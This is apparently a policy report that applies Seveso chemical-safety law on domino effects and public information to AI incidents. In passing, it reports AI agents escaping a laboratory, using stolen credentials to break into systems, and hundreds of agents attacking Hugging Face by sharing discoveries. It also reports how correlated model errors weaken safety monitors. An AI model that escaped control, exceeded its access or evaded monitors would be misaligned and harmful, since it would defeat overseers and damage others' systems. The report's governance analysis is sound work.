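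Rival governments have accepted this reasoning before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk starting a war. In October 1986, when an explosion crippled a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles off Bermuda, Moscow told Washington within about a day. The 1986 warning is weaker evidence than it looks, because the submarine had surfaced in waters the American navy watched closely, so the Soviet government could not have hidden the accident for long, and the two countries' leaders were about to meet.

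Governments in these cases tended to disclose a problem when they expected others to find out, and to keep quiet when they hoped to deal with it unnoticed. The laboratory's government would therefore probably try to recapture the model first and warn others only once that was clearly failing. An AI agreement could lead to earlier warnings by making discovery more likely. If companies reported break-ins by AI agents to their own governments, and those governments shared the reports with each other, they could ask the likely source country for an explanation, as WHO asked China.

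It could also make a warning easier to give. The three countries don't need to know how the laboratory built the model or what it was for. They need the addresses of the servers, the accounts the model is using and a request to shut them down. The UNECE system already lets a country restrict a report to the recipients it chooses. When Hugging Face first warned users in July to replace their access tokens, it did not yet know which model had attacked it. A government could send a similar message within an hour, though it would still have to admit that something had escaped.

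## Domino effects between sites and between AI systems

In chemical safety, a *domino effect* is an accident at one site that causes or worsens an accident at another. An AI model that escaped from a military laboratory and broke into a foreign power company would be a similar case. Larsen, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *Chemical Hazards Risk Management in Industrial Parks and Domino Effect Establishments*, a guide for Seveso inspectors, describe an example from Belgium. In 2008 a refinery lost power and its flare spread a film of oil over the surrounding area. Two days later a worker at another company was seriously burnt while changing an oxygen bottle, probably because the oil on the bottle caught fire.

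Accidents can also come close together because they have a *common cause*. If an earthquake breaks pipes at five factories, the fifth would have had its accident even if the other four had never been built. Sometimes unrelated accidents happen in the same week by chance.

To tell a domino effect from a common cause or a coincidence, investigators can ask whether the later accident would have happened without the earlier one. If not, it was a domino effect. If it would have happened anyway, they should look for a cause that affected both sites, and if they find none, the timing was probably a coincidence. The remedy depends on the cause, since a wider gap between two tanks can stop fire from spreading but doesn't protect them from an earthquake.

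A natural hazard can start a domino effect. In 1971, lightning struck an oil tank at Czechowice in Poland, the tank collapsed, and burning oil spread to three more tanks. The fire killed 33 people (Misuri, Antonioni and Cozzani, 2020, *Quantitative risk assessment of domino effect in Natech scenarios triggered by lightning*). A flood makes a domino effect more likely than lightning does, because it can damage several sites at once, cut off the electricity and cooling water that keep them safe, and occupy the fire service.

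### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 of the European Union directive requires the authority to identify groups of sites where one accident could lead to another. To do this, the authority can use information operators have already submitted, ask them for more, or send inspectors. If it knows something about a site's surroundings that the operator has not reported, it must tell the operator.

The operators in a group must then give each other enough information to account for the hazard of the whole area in their prevention policies, safety reports and internal plans. They must also cooperate to inform the public and any neighbouring sites that the directive does not cover, and to supply information for the external emergency plan. In Britain, the regulation *Domino effects and domino groups* requires the authority to give each operator the names and addresses of the others.

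Article 9 sets no distance for grouping sites, and inspectors told Larsen and colleagues that they lacked criteria for deciding which sites belong together. Fourteen countries reported a total of 353 groups, 282 of them in industrial parks, but some countries had not yet identified theirs. Some companies also disputed that they belonged to a group.

*Criteria for the identification and management of domino effects* (Marrazzo and Ricchiuti, 2025) proposes a procedure for Italy. The authority takes each site's accident scenarios, maps the area that each could damage, and provisionally groups the site with any other site inside that area. If the information is missing, the authority assumes damage up to 1,000 metres from the site's boundary. The operators then exchange data on their tanks and pipes and calculate whether an accident could spread. A company stays in the group unless the calculations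 rule this out, so it cannot leave while information is missing.

Neighbouring sites outside the directive are the weak point because they are entitled to information but have no duty under Article 9 to give any. In 2008 a palm oil fire in Aarhus, Denmark, broke out next to an upper-tier site that stored formalin and methanol. The fire did not spread, but most of the inspectors said they had little ability to recognise such risks or make the neighbour reduce them.

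### How engineers calculate whether a fire will spread

An accident at one storage tank can spread to the next through heat, blast or flying fragments. *Performance evaluation of typical automatic technical safety barriers* (Wang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) reviewed 138 storage tank accidents and found that the most common step was from one fire to another, at about 42 per cent.

Engineers usually start with a *damage threshold*, a level below which they assume the neighbouring tank survives. For heat, *Improved pool fire initiated domino effect assessment in atmospheric tank farms* gives two common values, 15 and 30 kilowatts per square metre, compared with about one for strong sunshine. For blast, *Flammable Substances in Korea Considering the Domino Effect* uses 24 kilopascals, roughly a quarter of normal air pressure. Fragments don't weaken steadily with distance, so engineers instead estimate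 the chance that one hits a tank. In the 1984 disaster at a liquefied gas depot near Mexico City, which killed about 500 people, one tank landed about 1.2 kilometres away, farther than the Italian default distance.

Suppose petrol is burning across the top of a 5,000-cubic-metre tank, 23.7 metres wide, and the company next door has an identical tank. Wang and colleagues give the burning rate as 0.055 kilograms per square metre per second, and each kilogram releases 44,000 kilojoules. The burning surface is 441 square metres, so the fire produces 441 × 0.055 × 44,000, or about 1.07 million kilowatts. Thick smoke hides much of the flame, so if 13 per cent of the heat leaves as radiation, about 139,000 kilowatts spreads out in all directions.

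If the gap between the tanks is 9.5 metres, the wall of the neighbouring tank is 21.3 metres from the centre of the fire. A sphere of that radius has an area of about 5,700 square metres, so each square metre of the wall receives about 24 kilowatts. The same calculation works for wider gaps.

| Gap between the tanks | Heat (kW per square metre) | Above the threshold of 15? | Time to failure | Chance of failure |
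|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 m | 24 | Yes | 8 minutes | 67% |
| 14.2 m | 16 | Yes | 12 minutes | 34% |
| 19.0 m | 12 | No | 18 minutes | 13% |
| 23.7 m | 9 | No | 25 minutes | 4% |

The last two columns use formulas common in this kind of analysis. The first gives the time to failure t, in seconds, for a tank of volume V, in cubic metres, under heat I: ln t = 9.9 − 1.13 ln I − 0.0000267 V. The second, a *probit*, converts that time into a probability of failure. It assumes that firefighters can seldom save a tank that would fail within 5 minutes, which gives about a 90 per cent chance of failure, but usually can if they have 20 minutes, which gives about 10 per cent.

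The threshold is only good for a first sorting. With a cut-off of 15, an engineer would ignore a tank with a 13 per cent chance of failing, and with a cut-off of 30, they would ignore all four tanks. The probabilities are also rough, because treating the fire as a single point is inaccurate at such short range and wind can bend the flames towards the next tank.

A chain of tank fires gets harder to stop as it grows. A tank that receives 9 kilowatts per square metre from one fire has a 4 per cent chance of failing. If a second fire at the same distance doubles the heat, the chance rises to about 40 per cent. Water spray can lower the risk by delaying failure. Wang and colleagues cite simulations in which it gave a tank 5 to 20 extra minutes before failing, and 10 more minutes would cut the nearest tank's chance of failing from 67 to about 14 per cent.

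### Buncefield, December 2005

On the evening of 10 December 2005 a pipeline began to fill a petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. At about three in the morning the tank's gauge stuck, so the control room saw a steady level while petrol kept arriving. A separate switch that should have stopped the flow failed. Petrol began to overflow at about 5:40 and formed a low cloud of vapour, which drifted past the site boundary and exploded at 6:01.

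The fires that followed the explosion spread to more than 20 tanks, including those of a neighbouring pipeline company, and burned for days. Forty-three people were injured and nobody died, largely because it was early on a Sunday. Larsen and colleagues report that the explosion left 80 of the more than 600 businesses in the industrial park next door destroyed or unusable.

The spread to the other company's tanks was a domino effect. The wrecked offices were not part of it, because they contained nothing that could cause a further major accident, but their owners needed the information as much as the pipeline company did. The calculation above would not have predicted any of this. Before Buncefield, planners generally assumed that the worst case at such a depot was a burning pool of fuel, and did not expect petrol vapour to explode so violently in the open air.

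### One compromised system opening the way to another

With AI, credentials do what heat does between tanks, as when Claude used stolen ones to get further into a security company's systems.

Criminals had used the same route on a much larger scale in August 2025. They broke into the systems behind Drift, an AI chat assistant that businesses put on their websites. Drift held access tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep their sales records. The criminals used the tokens to copy data for about ten days, and Google's investigators estimated that this potentially affected more than 700 organisations. They then searched the data for passwords to other services, the next step in the chain. On 20 August, Salesforce and the company behind Drift cancelled all of Drift's tokens at once, which closed the route for every customer.

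This is a domino effect by the test above, because the customers would have kept their data if Drift had been secure. Distance did not protect them, but a token that expires after an hour, or that can read only one type of record, can limit how far a breach spreads, much as a wider gap between tanks limits the spread of an accident.

### Shared suppliers and shared mistakes

Many services can also fail together because they rely on one supplier. On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, failed for about three hours. A database change had doubled the size of a file its software used to recognise automated visitors. ChatGPT and Claude, which come from competing developers, both became hard to reach, so a business that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

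Cloudflare's failure spread to its customers as a domino effect, but ChatGPT and Claude failed from a common cause, since neither brought down the other. A business that wants a reliable backup has to check what its two suppliers both depend on.

AI models can make the same mistakes as each other, as well as depend on the same suppliers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on the questions both got wrong. On a test with four possible answers, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. On a harder test with up to ten answers, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different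 companies had built them.

Later studies also found that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the other models often outvoted it.

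Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since an exam question may have one very tempting wrong answer that would mislead people too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using the other models to estimate, for each question, how often two wrong answers would match. This is the right correction for finding which two models are unusually alike. It matters less to an emergency planner, who has to worry about mistakes that every model makes, whatever the reason.

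If three monitors each miss 10 per cent of attacks, together they miss one attack in a thousand if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent if they all miss the same ones. None of these studies measured how well models detect attacks, so the true combined miss rate is unknown. The nearest evidence is an experiment in which Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models weaker than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes.

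Shared judgement can also affect people directly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 companies that each used a randomly chosen model to screen job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the companies had ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent would have got none. Some of the difference is legitimate, because all 20 companies used the same job description and some applicants were a poor fit for it.

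### Agents that amplify each other's errors

Agents that exchange messages can pass on mistakes. A bad idea spreads if each agent that adopts it passes it to more than one other on average, and dies out if the average is below one. Suppose that each agent's message reaches four others and that half of them adopt the idea. The number of new adopters then doubles each round, and the tenth round adds more than a thousand. If a check catches enough messages that only one recipient in five adopts the idea, the average falls to 0.8 and the idea dies out without further action.

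The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case, but the hundreds of agents that joined it didn't necessarily prompt each other to do so. They ran on closely related models and many had impossible tasks, and these common causes might have led them to try something similar even if they had exchanged no messages.

The agents' messages to one another and their shared training probably both contributed. The agents used one another's discoveries, so they were not cheating independently, and the training made them receptive to those discoveries. To find out how much each mattered, a developer could repeat the test in a sealed sandbox without the message board and count how many agents still tried to get out. If the messages were the main cause, removing the board would be enough, but otherwise the developer would have to change the training.

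### The outages of November 2026

Several American organisations had serious computer failures within a week in November 2026, and many people suspected a connection. The table lists the causes the organisations gave, as reported in *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (ABC News, 2026) and *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

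| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 November | Microsoft 365, including email | A hidden defect in a network fix, and a failure during a server upgrade |
| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's network | Work to replace old cables flooded an older system with data |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A "technology issue" in applications that pilots use |
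| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott's website and app | A technical issue with signing in |
| 17 November | A classified network at the NSA | Scheduled maintenance |

Grantham-Philips and colleagues date the Microsoft outage to 11 November, but *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites Microsoft's review, according to which it began on 12 November and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. The aviation failure stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled 12,462 flights that day.

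The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest tech outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is 'fine'* (2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Jack Reed wanted more explanation.

The domino effects occurred within single incidents. JPMorgan's bug delayed transactions at several other large banks, and the aviation network's failure grounded airlines whose own computers worked. Nothing in the stated causes suggests that Microsoft's outage led to the aviation failure, or that either led to Apple's.

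The best evidence for a common cause concerns the NSA. After an October alert about serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, organisations rushed to install security fixes. AI tools had helped to find the flaws. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching and that this had happened at the NSA. His statement can be consistent with the agency's own account if staff installed the fixes during the scheduled maintenance.

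Nobody has shown that the PHP alert caused any of the others. At least four of the seven failures followed a change that staff made to a working system, but changes often cause computer failures in any week. The failures had a similar kind of cause, which is different from one event affecting them all.

Coincidence, along with the attention that the first outages attracted, is therefore a reasonable explanation for most of the cluster. ABC News reports that a few thousand of Apple's hundreds of millions of users complained, which might not have made the news a week earlier. But "no evidence" of a link is weak reassurance, because it rests mostly on short statements from the organisations themselves. Microsoft did not say what its network fix was for. Without knowing how many outages happen in an ordinary week, outsiders can't judge how unusual seven were.

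Urgent patching could still cause simultaneous failures on a larger scale. On 17 November American officials told organisations to install another fix, for Java, a language that many big companies rely on. When everyone installs the same fix in the same few days, a fault in it could stop them all at once. Authorities could ask essential services to install fixes in stages, so that hospitals in one region finish before those in the next begin. But those that install last would stay exposed for longer, and Google has reported that attackers use AI to study new fixes and work out the flaws behind them.

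### What an Article 9 for AI would require

The companies could not define the groups alone, because no company can see all the connections between the others. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office would be a natural choice to do it, since it already supervises developers of the most capable models. In the United States it could be CISA, which knows the operators of essential services. Either would have to group companies by dependence instead of distance. They could adapt the Italian procedure by replacing its 1,000-metre default with one such as "any company whose systems the developer's agents hold credentials for". Companies that met this description would then have to show why they did not belong in the group.

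An AI counterpart of Article 9 would also have to cover shared suppliers. Article 9 deals with accidents that spread from one site to another, so a direct copy would not cover two rival AI services that both depend on Cloudflare. European financial supervisors have a better model. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to give supervisors a register of their technology suppliers. The supervisors used the registers to find the suppliers on which many firms depended, and in November 2025 they named 19 as critical. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

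The companies in a group would need to share fairly little information. A chemical company tells its neighbour what is in its tanks and how far the heat from a fire would reach, without revealing its recipes. An AI developer could keep its weights and training methods secret and still tell the others which outside systems its agents can reach, when it is running dangerous tests, and whom to call at night. Companies that use its models would report which essential services depend on those models and what they would switch to if the models stopped working.

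Even this would make companies nervous. Etienne observes in *Making sense of inter-organizational 'safe spaces' in business regulation* that businesses are generally unwilling to share sensitive information with regulators or competitors, and discusses special forums meant to overcome this. Competition law gives them one legitimate reason, because rivals who exchange plans for new models or details of their capacity could be restricting competition. Sharing a telephone number or a warning about a stolen password carries little of that risk, and a 2015 US law protects companies from antitrust claims when they exchange information on cyber threats. It is less clear whether that protection would cover a list of each company's suppliers.

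Much of the problem would go away if each company reported to the authority, which would pass on only what the others needed, much as Article 9 already requires it to pass on facts that an operator lacks. This would also take less work, because each company would need only one arrangement, with the authority. If the companies dealt with each other directly, twenty of them would need 190 separate arrangements and a thousand would need 499,500.

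The need for secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because a complete map of who depends on whom would show an attacker where to strike. The councils at Severnside keep their site scenarios confidential for similar reasons. The authority could give each company only its own part of the map, but it would still hold the whole, and a breach there would expose all the companies. Intruders took control of an unclassified CIA system that same November, so officials can't assume they would keep the map safe.

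Copying Article 9 literally would not work for AI, because a large cloud provider has millions of customers and a group that included them all would be useless. Seveso law avoids this problem by placing full duties only on sites with enough of a dangerous substance, and the group just has to inform everyone else. An AI version could include a customer if its failure would endanger other people or stop other essential services. That would cover a hospital network or an electricity company, but not a restaurant that uses a chatbot to take bookings.

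## Telling people about the danger in advance

People who live near a hazardous site need to know less about it than the company next door does, but they need to know it before an accident, and many would never think to ask. A *duty to inform* is a legal duty to tell people about a danger and what to do, before any accident and without being asked. Under the Seveso directive, this duty results in booklets like the one at Severnside, which tells residents to go indoors when the sirens sound. AI developers now publish a good deal about the dangers of their models, but almost none of it tells people outside the company what to do.

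### Telling people who have not asked

The directive has several rules about information, and they are easy to confuse because they cover the same sites and often the same people.

| Rule | When it applies | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to inform | Before any accident | The authority or the operator |
| Right to ask | At any time | The resident |
| Consultation | Before officials approve a new site or an emergency plan | Officials, who invite comments |
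| Alarm | During an accident | The operator or the emergency services |
| Account of what happened | After an accident | The authority |

A right to request information helps only people who already know there is something to ask about. Consultation gives residents a say in a decision but may not teach them what to do in an emergency. An alarm doesn't help people who have never learned to recognize its sound.

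The Joint Research Centre's *Information to the public and Major Accident Hazards*, a discussion paper for inspectors, points out that the directive does not explicitly connect the advice sent to residents with the external emergency plan, so each country has to make that connection itself. If nobody does, a booklet could tell people to stay indoors while the plan assumes they will leave. An authority also has no duty to tell the public when it exempts a site from having an external plan.

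### Article 14 and Annex V

Annex V of the European Union directive lists the information that must always be public, including online, for every site in either tier. It includes the operator's name and the site's address, confirmation that the site comes under the directive, and a simple explanation of what happens there. It also includes the common names of the dangerous substances and their main dangers, how the public will be warned, how to behave in an accident, the date of the last inspection visit, and where to learn more. The advice on behaviour can be a pointer to a web page.

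For upper-tier sites, Annex V adds the main accident scenarios, their possible effects and the measures to control them. The public must also get suitable extracts from the external emergency plan, including advice to follow the emergency services' instructions.

The duty to inform, in the strict sense, applies only to upper-tier sites. Safety instructions must be sent to everyone likely to be affected, including schools, hospitals, other places the public uses, and neighbouring sites in a domino group. They must be sent at least every five years, so a family that moves in a month after the last delivery could wait nearly five years for a booklet.

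Anyone can also ask for an upper-tier site's safety report and its list of dangerous substances. If parts of the report are confidential, the authority must still provide an amended version that describes the general hazards and their possible effects.

Article 14 does not specify who must inform people. *Good Practice Report* (Struckl and Wood, 2024) summarises what inspectors from 25 countries described at a series of meetings in 2022. In 14 countries the operator publishes the information, alone or with an authority, and in the other 11 an authority does it. In about two thirds of the countries the operator also estimates who is in range, usually based on the worst accident that seems plausible. If the operator underestimates that accident, fewer people receive the information.

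People near a lower-tier site have to look the information up. Struckl and Wood recommend sending it to these people too, because a site's legal tier matters little to someone in the path of its smoke, and people without advice may do something unsafe.

### Whether people receive and understand it

The European Commission reports that in 2022 the Annex V information was permanently available for 96 per cent of all sites. Safety instructions were "actively made available" around 96 per cent of upper-tier sites, up from 91 per cent in the previous period. The most common means was the internet, which 22 countries used, while five used leaflets. A web page doesn't reach people who haven't looked for it, so the figure for safety instructions probably measures publication more than delivery.

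The page may also be hard to find. The Joint Research Centre says that when each operator publishes on its own website, people who do not already know where to look can struggle to find the information. Some operators post a notice on the site's fence or keep printed copies at the gatehouse, but these help only people who go to the plant.

Officials know much less about whether people understand the advice. Nearly all the countries at the 2022 meetings said they did not check, and the directive does not require them to. Technical experts usually write the text, and no country described a role for communications specialists. The Joint Research Centre found very few cases where anyone had identified the readers and what they needed to know. Struckl and Wood add that people tend to take little interest in a risk until there is an emergency, and by then it is too late to send them a booklet.

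The research on public education is more encouraging. EPA (2026), which proposes changes to American rules on chemical accidents, cites a 2020 review of studies on informing people before an emergency and its 2025 update. The update found that any such education improved people's knowledge and their intention to act, and that more intensive training did more. Intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour, and the reviews covered mass-casualty emergencies in general, not people living beside a chemical plant. Even so, they suggest that a leaflet every five years is close to the least that could work.

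Struckl and Wood suggest asking doctors and teachers to explain the risks, since people trust them and they are used to putting technical matters plainly. In Deer Park, Texas, a town of refineries and chemical plants, children learn from Wally Wise Guy, a cartoon turtle who pulls into his shell when there is danger outside. The Joint Research Centre thinks trust has to come before information, because people may reject accurate advice from a company they distrust, and more of it will not help. It describes sites where senior managers regularly meet a group of residents, so that the managers hear complaints before an accident happens.

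### Bhopal and the American right to know

On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal owned by the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The plant had a siren for the public, but staff switched it off soon after it first sounded. Nobody had told the people living next to the plant what it stored or how to protect themselves. Many ran, which made them breathe in more of the gas, and doctors did not know what they were treating. Lying low with a wet cloth over the face would have given some protection, and a leaflet could have told residents this in advance.

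The following August, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986. Under the Act, companies report the hazardous chemicals they store, and local committees write emergency plans and review them every year. The committees include elected officials, firefighters, health workers, journalists, residents' groups and the companies.

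The American law mostly gives people a right to ask for information. A committee must publish a yearly notice in local newspapers of where people can see the emergency plan and the chemical lists, but it does not have to send anyone instructions. The fertiliser company at West, Texas, had declared its ammonium nitrate to the state before the 2013 explosion, so residents could have asked about it.

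A resident who asks about the danger may find nobody to answer. EPA cites a 2023 survey that counted 2,554 active emergency planning committees and about 1,236, roughly a third of the total, that were inactive or of unknown status.

Sending everyone a booklet would be a large job. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, says that more than 177 million Americans, about half the population, live within the worst-case zone of at least one chemical site.

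### Whether disclosure helps attackers

In the 1990s the EPA began collecting worst-case calculations like the one for the ethylene oxide tank. It planned to put them on the internet, but security officials objected that a searchable database would help terrorists find the plants where an attack could kill the most people. Congress restricted access in 1999, and the rules have changed repeatedly since.

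| Year | What the government did |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Put the worst-case analyses on paper in at least 50 reading rooms, with a limit of ten sites a month for each visitor |
| 2017 | Adopted a rule that companies must give anyone who asks chemical hazard information within 45 days |
| 2019 | Withdrew that rule on security grounds |
| 2024 | Restored it for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles, and opened an online database with a map |
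| 2025 | Took the database offline |
| 2026 | Proposed an online database with no map, which people could search only by county or site name, in place of the right to ask companies |

EPA's 2000 summary of the rule, *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, reports the government's conclusion that public access to chemical safety information would give companies a reason to reduce the risk of accidents, but that an internet database would increase the risk of deliberate releases. Visitors to a reading room therefore had to show photo identification and could take handwritten notes but not make copies.

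The government also set up a service that told people whether an address might lie within a danger zone. It explained which agencies to ask but did not name the site. This gave a worried parent a useful answer while revealing very little to a terrorist, though the parent still had to take several more steps to learn what to do.

The dispute over the newer database was similar. The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters' *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025) argued that online access saves lives. EHN's *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure*, a summary of reporting by The Lever, says that EPA closed the database after the American Chemistry Council and other industry groups asked it to, citing security. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that too much transparency can help terrorists, criminals and hostile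 states choose targets.

The evidence on attacks slightly favours disclosure. EPA cites a collection of 84 deliberate acts against chemical and petrochemical sites, which includes no terrorist attack on the process industries in North America since the 1970s. It also says it knows of no new data linking disclosure to crime. But the most sensitive figures have been off the internet since 2000, so the record can't show what would happen if they were online. EPA's better example is the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of companies' emissions that it says has not increased security risks. However, the inventory lists mostly routine emissions, which are of limited use to an attacker.

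Cost is a weaker argument against disclosure. EPA estimated that the 2024 duties would cost companies $12.8 million a year, and its *Fact Sheet* counts about 11,500 regulated sites, so the average is about $1,100 per site a year. EDGI (2026), a group that tracks public environmental data, calls the burden negligible beside the companies' revenues. The proposal would also end the duty to provide the information in other languages, so some people living nearest to a plant might be unable to read it.

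European officials have similar worries about security. The Joint Research Centre warns that the person most interested in an online safety report may be a criminal on the other side of the world, and at least one country publishes nothing electronically for security reasons. But residents need to know what the siren sounds like and what to do when it starts. Publishing this gives away almost nothing that an attacker wants to know, such as where the chemical is, how much there is and how many people it could kill, so security is a poor reason for leaving it out.

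### What the public learns about AI

California has the most detailed American rules on what AI developers must publish. Section 22757.12 of its Business and Professions Code, part of SB 53, requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies if so, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it responds to critical safety incidents. It must also cover the risks from the company's own use of its models.

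Developers must also publish a *transparency report* with each new model, giving the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers (those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the news site CalMatters) must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators.

A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Unlike Article 14's rules for safety reports, the law sets no minimum that must stay readable. The public also cannot see the incident reports or the summaries of internal risks that developers send to the state, so people learn least about unreleased models.

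The Annex V list can serve as a checklist for these documents.

| Annex V item | Nearest thing California requires | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's name and site address | The developer's website, but not where its models run | Partial |
| Confirmation that the site is under the law and has filed its papers | Nothing explicit, though a published framework implies it | Weak |
| Activities, in simple terms | Intended uses, languages and restrictions for each released model | Good |
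| Dangerous substances and their main dangers, in simple terms | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, from large developers | Partial |
| How the public will receive a warning, and what to do | Nothing | None |
| Date of the last inspection | The extent to which outside evaluators took part | Weak |
| Where to learn more | A way to contact the developer | Good |
| Accident scenarios, effects and controls | Risk thresholds and safeguards, in the framework | Partial |
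| Duty to prepare on site and work with the emergency services | How the developer responds to incidents, without the emergency services | Partial |
| Extracts from the external emergency plan | Nothing, since no such plan exists | None |
| Whether an accident could affect another country | Nothing | None |

The documents are strongest on what the company makes and how it manages risk, but they contain nothing about how people outside the company would learn of an accident or protect themselves. They also don't meet the requirement for simple terms, and most read as if specialists wrote them for other specialists. A hospital manager could read a whole framework and learn at what point the company would add safeguards against biological weapons, but still not know what to tell staff about an accident.

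Developers could publish more than the law requires, but few seem likely to. Rishi Bommasani, who works with a Stanford University group that tracks openness in the industry, told CalMatters shortly before the law took effect that only three of the 13 companies the group studied regularly reported incidents. The companies' average transparency score had also fallen over the year. Under Europe's voluntary code of practice, developers need to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

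### What advice would be worth sending

A missing instruction matters only if there is useful advice to give. Chemical planners can usually tell people to go indoors, but for AI, whether there is useful advice depends on who receives it.

Ordinary people can use a different password for each account, turn on two-step sign-in, install updates and keep a copy of important files offline. They can also ring back on a number they already know when a relative or a bank asks for money, since AI can imitate a voice. If an AI failure cut off electricity or card payments, they would need water, a torch and some cash. This general advice is sensible, but it would be the same or nearly the same without AI, and most people have heard it before.

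A government could send advance information about the dangers of AI to everyone. In November 2024 Sweden posted a booklet on preparing for crisis or war to more than five million households, and it did not have to map the danger first. The booklet advises people to be able to manage for a week on their own. A page on AI in a booklet like this would cost little, and would probably be better than a separate booklet, which people would expect to contain more. The most useful thing to include might be where genuine warnings will appear, because anyone with an AI model could write a convincing false one.

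The people who run computer systems can do much more. When Hugging Face advised them in July to replace access tokens and review recent activity, they could act on it immediately. Before an incident, they could list the passwords and tokens they have given to AI services, practise cancelling them all at once, and keep activity records long enough to investigate a break-in.

Developers have some information that would help these administrators, such as the internet addresses their test agents use and a telephone number that someone answers at night. California's list requires only a way for people to contact the developer, which could be a web form. Publishing the addresses would not help with agents that had moved to rented servers.

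Hospitals need instructions for working while the computers are down. Staff can print medication lists at regular intervals, keep telephone numbers on paper, and find out which equipment stops working when an outside service fails. Managers also need to know which suppliers use AI models that could fail together.

Sending hospitals good advice may not be enough. In May 2017 WannaCry, malicious software that spread by itself, disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital trusts in England, according to the National Audit Office. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, and the health service's digital agency had sent alerts telling trusts to install it. The auditors found that the infected organisations could have protected themselves with fairly simple steps, and that the health department had no formal way to check whether they had taken them. Most Seveso countries also do not check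 what happened to their advice after publishing it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An estimated 70 per cent of websites use PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. Researchers normally report a flaw privately and keep it secret until there is a fix, but this time word leaked early.

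The leak was of some use to defenders, because the owner of a website can limit who reaches it without knowing exactly what is wrong. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and others temporarily limited access to their sites. But the leak also showed attackers where to look, and many people feared that attackers with AI tools would find and use the flaws before most owners had installed the fixes.

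Publishing a fix can expose people too, because attackers can work out the flaw from it. *4 Things we Learned About WP2Shell This Week* (2026), by the security company CybelAngel, reports that WordPress, a popular program for building websites, fixed two flaws on 17 July. Used together, the flaws let an anonymous attacker take complete control of a standard website. Confirmed attacks followed within three days.

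The PHP flaws did less damage than people had feared, at least at first. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK. The warning may be the reason, since many owners acted on it, but nobody can count the attacks it prevented, so a warning that works can look exaggerated afterwards. The warning also disrupted some readers' use of the sites, and the rush to install fixes later contributed to the outage at the NSA.

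A general public warning would have achieved very little here. Most internet users visit PHP websites but can't repair them, and many small businesses don't know that their website runs on PHP. It was therefore most useful to warn the hosting companies, which could install the fix for thousands of customers at once.

A warning can also leave out details that would help attackers. On 25 October 2022 the developers of OpenSSL, software that encrypts internet traffic, announced that they would release a fix for a critical flaw a week later, but gave no technical details. Administrators had a week to find out which of their systems used the affected version, while attackers learned only that there was a flaw somewhere in a very large program. By the time the fix came out, the developers had lowered the flaw's rating from critical to high, so some of that week's urgent work had been for a smaller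 danger than people expected.

### False alarms, panic and pressure on companies

Officials often hold back warnings for fear of panic. The sociologist Lee Clarke argued in a 2002 article that panic is rare in disasters and that people usually help one another. A more common problem is that people who do not trust the advice do more than it asks. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. The advice covered about 3,500 people, but about 144,000 left. Official information had been confused for two days, and many families decided not to rely on it.

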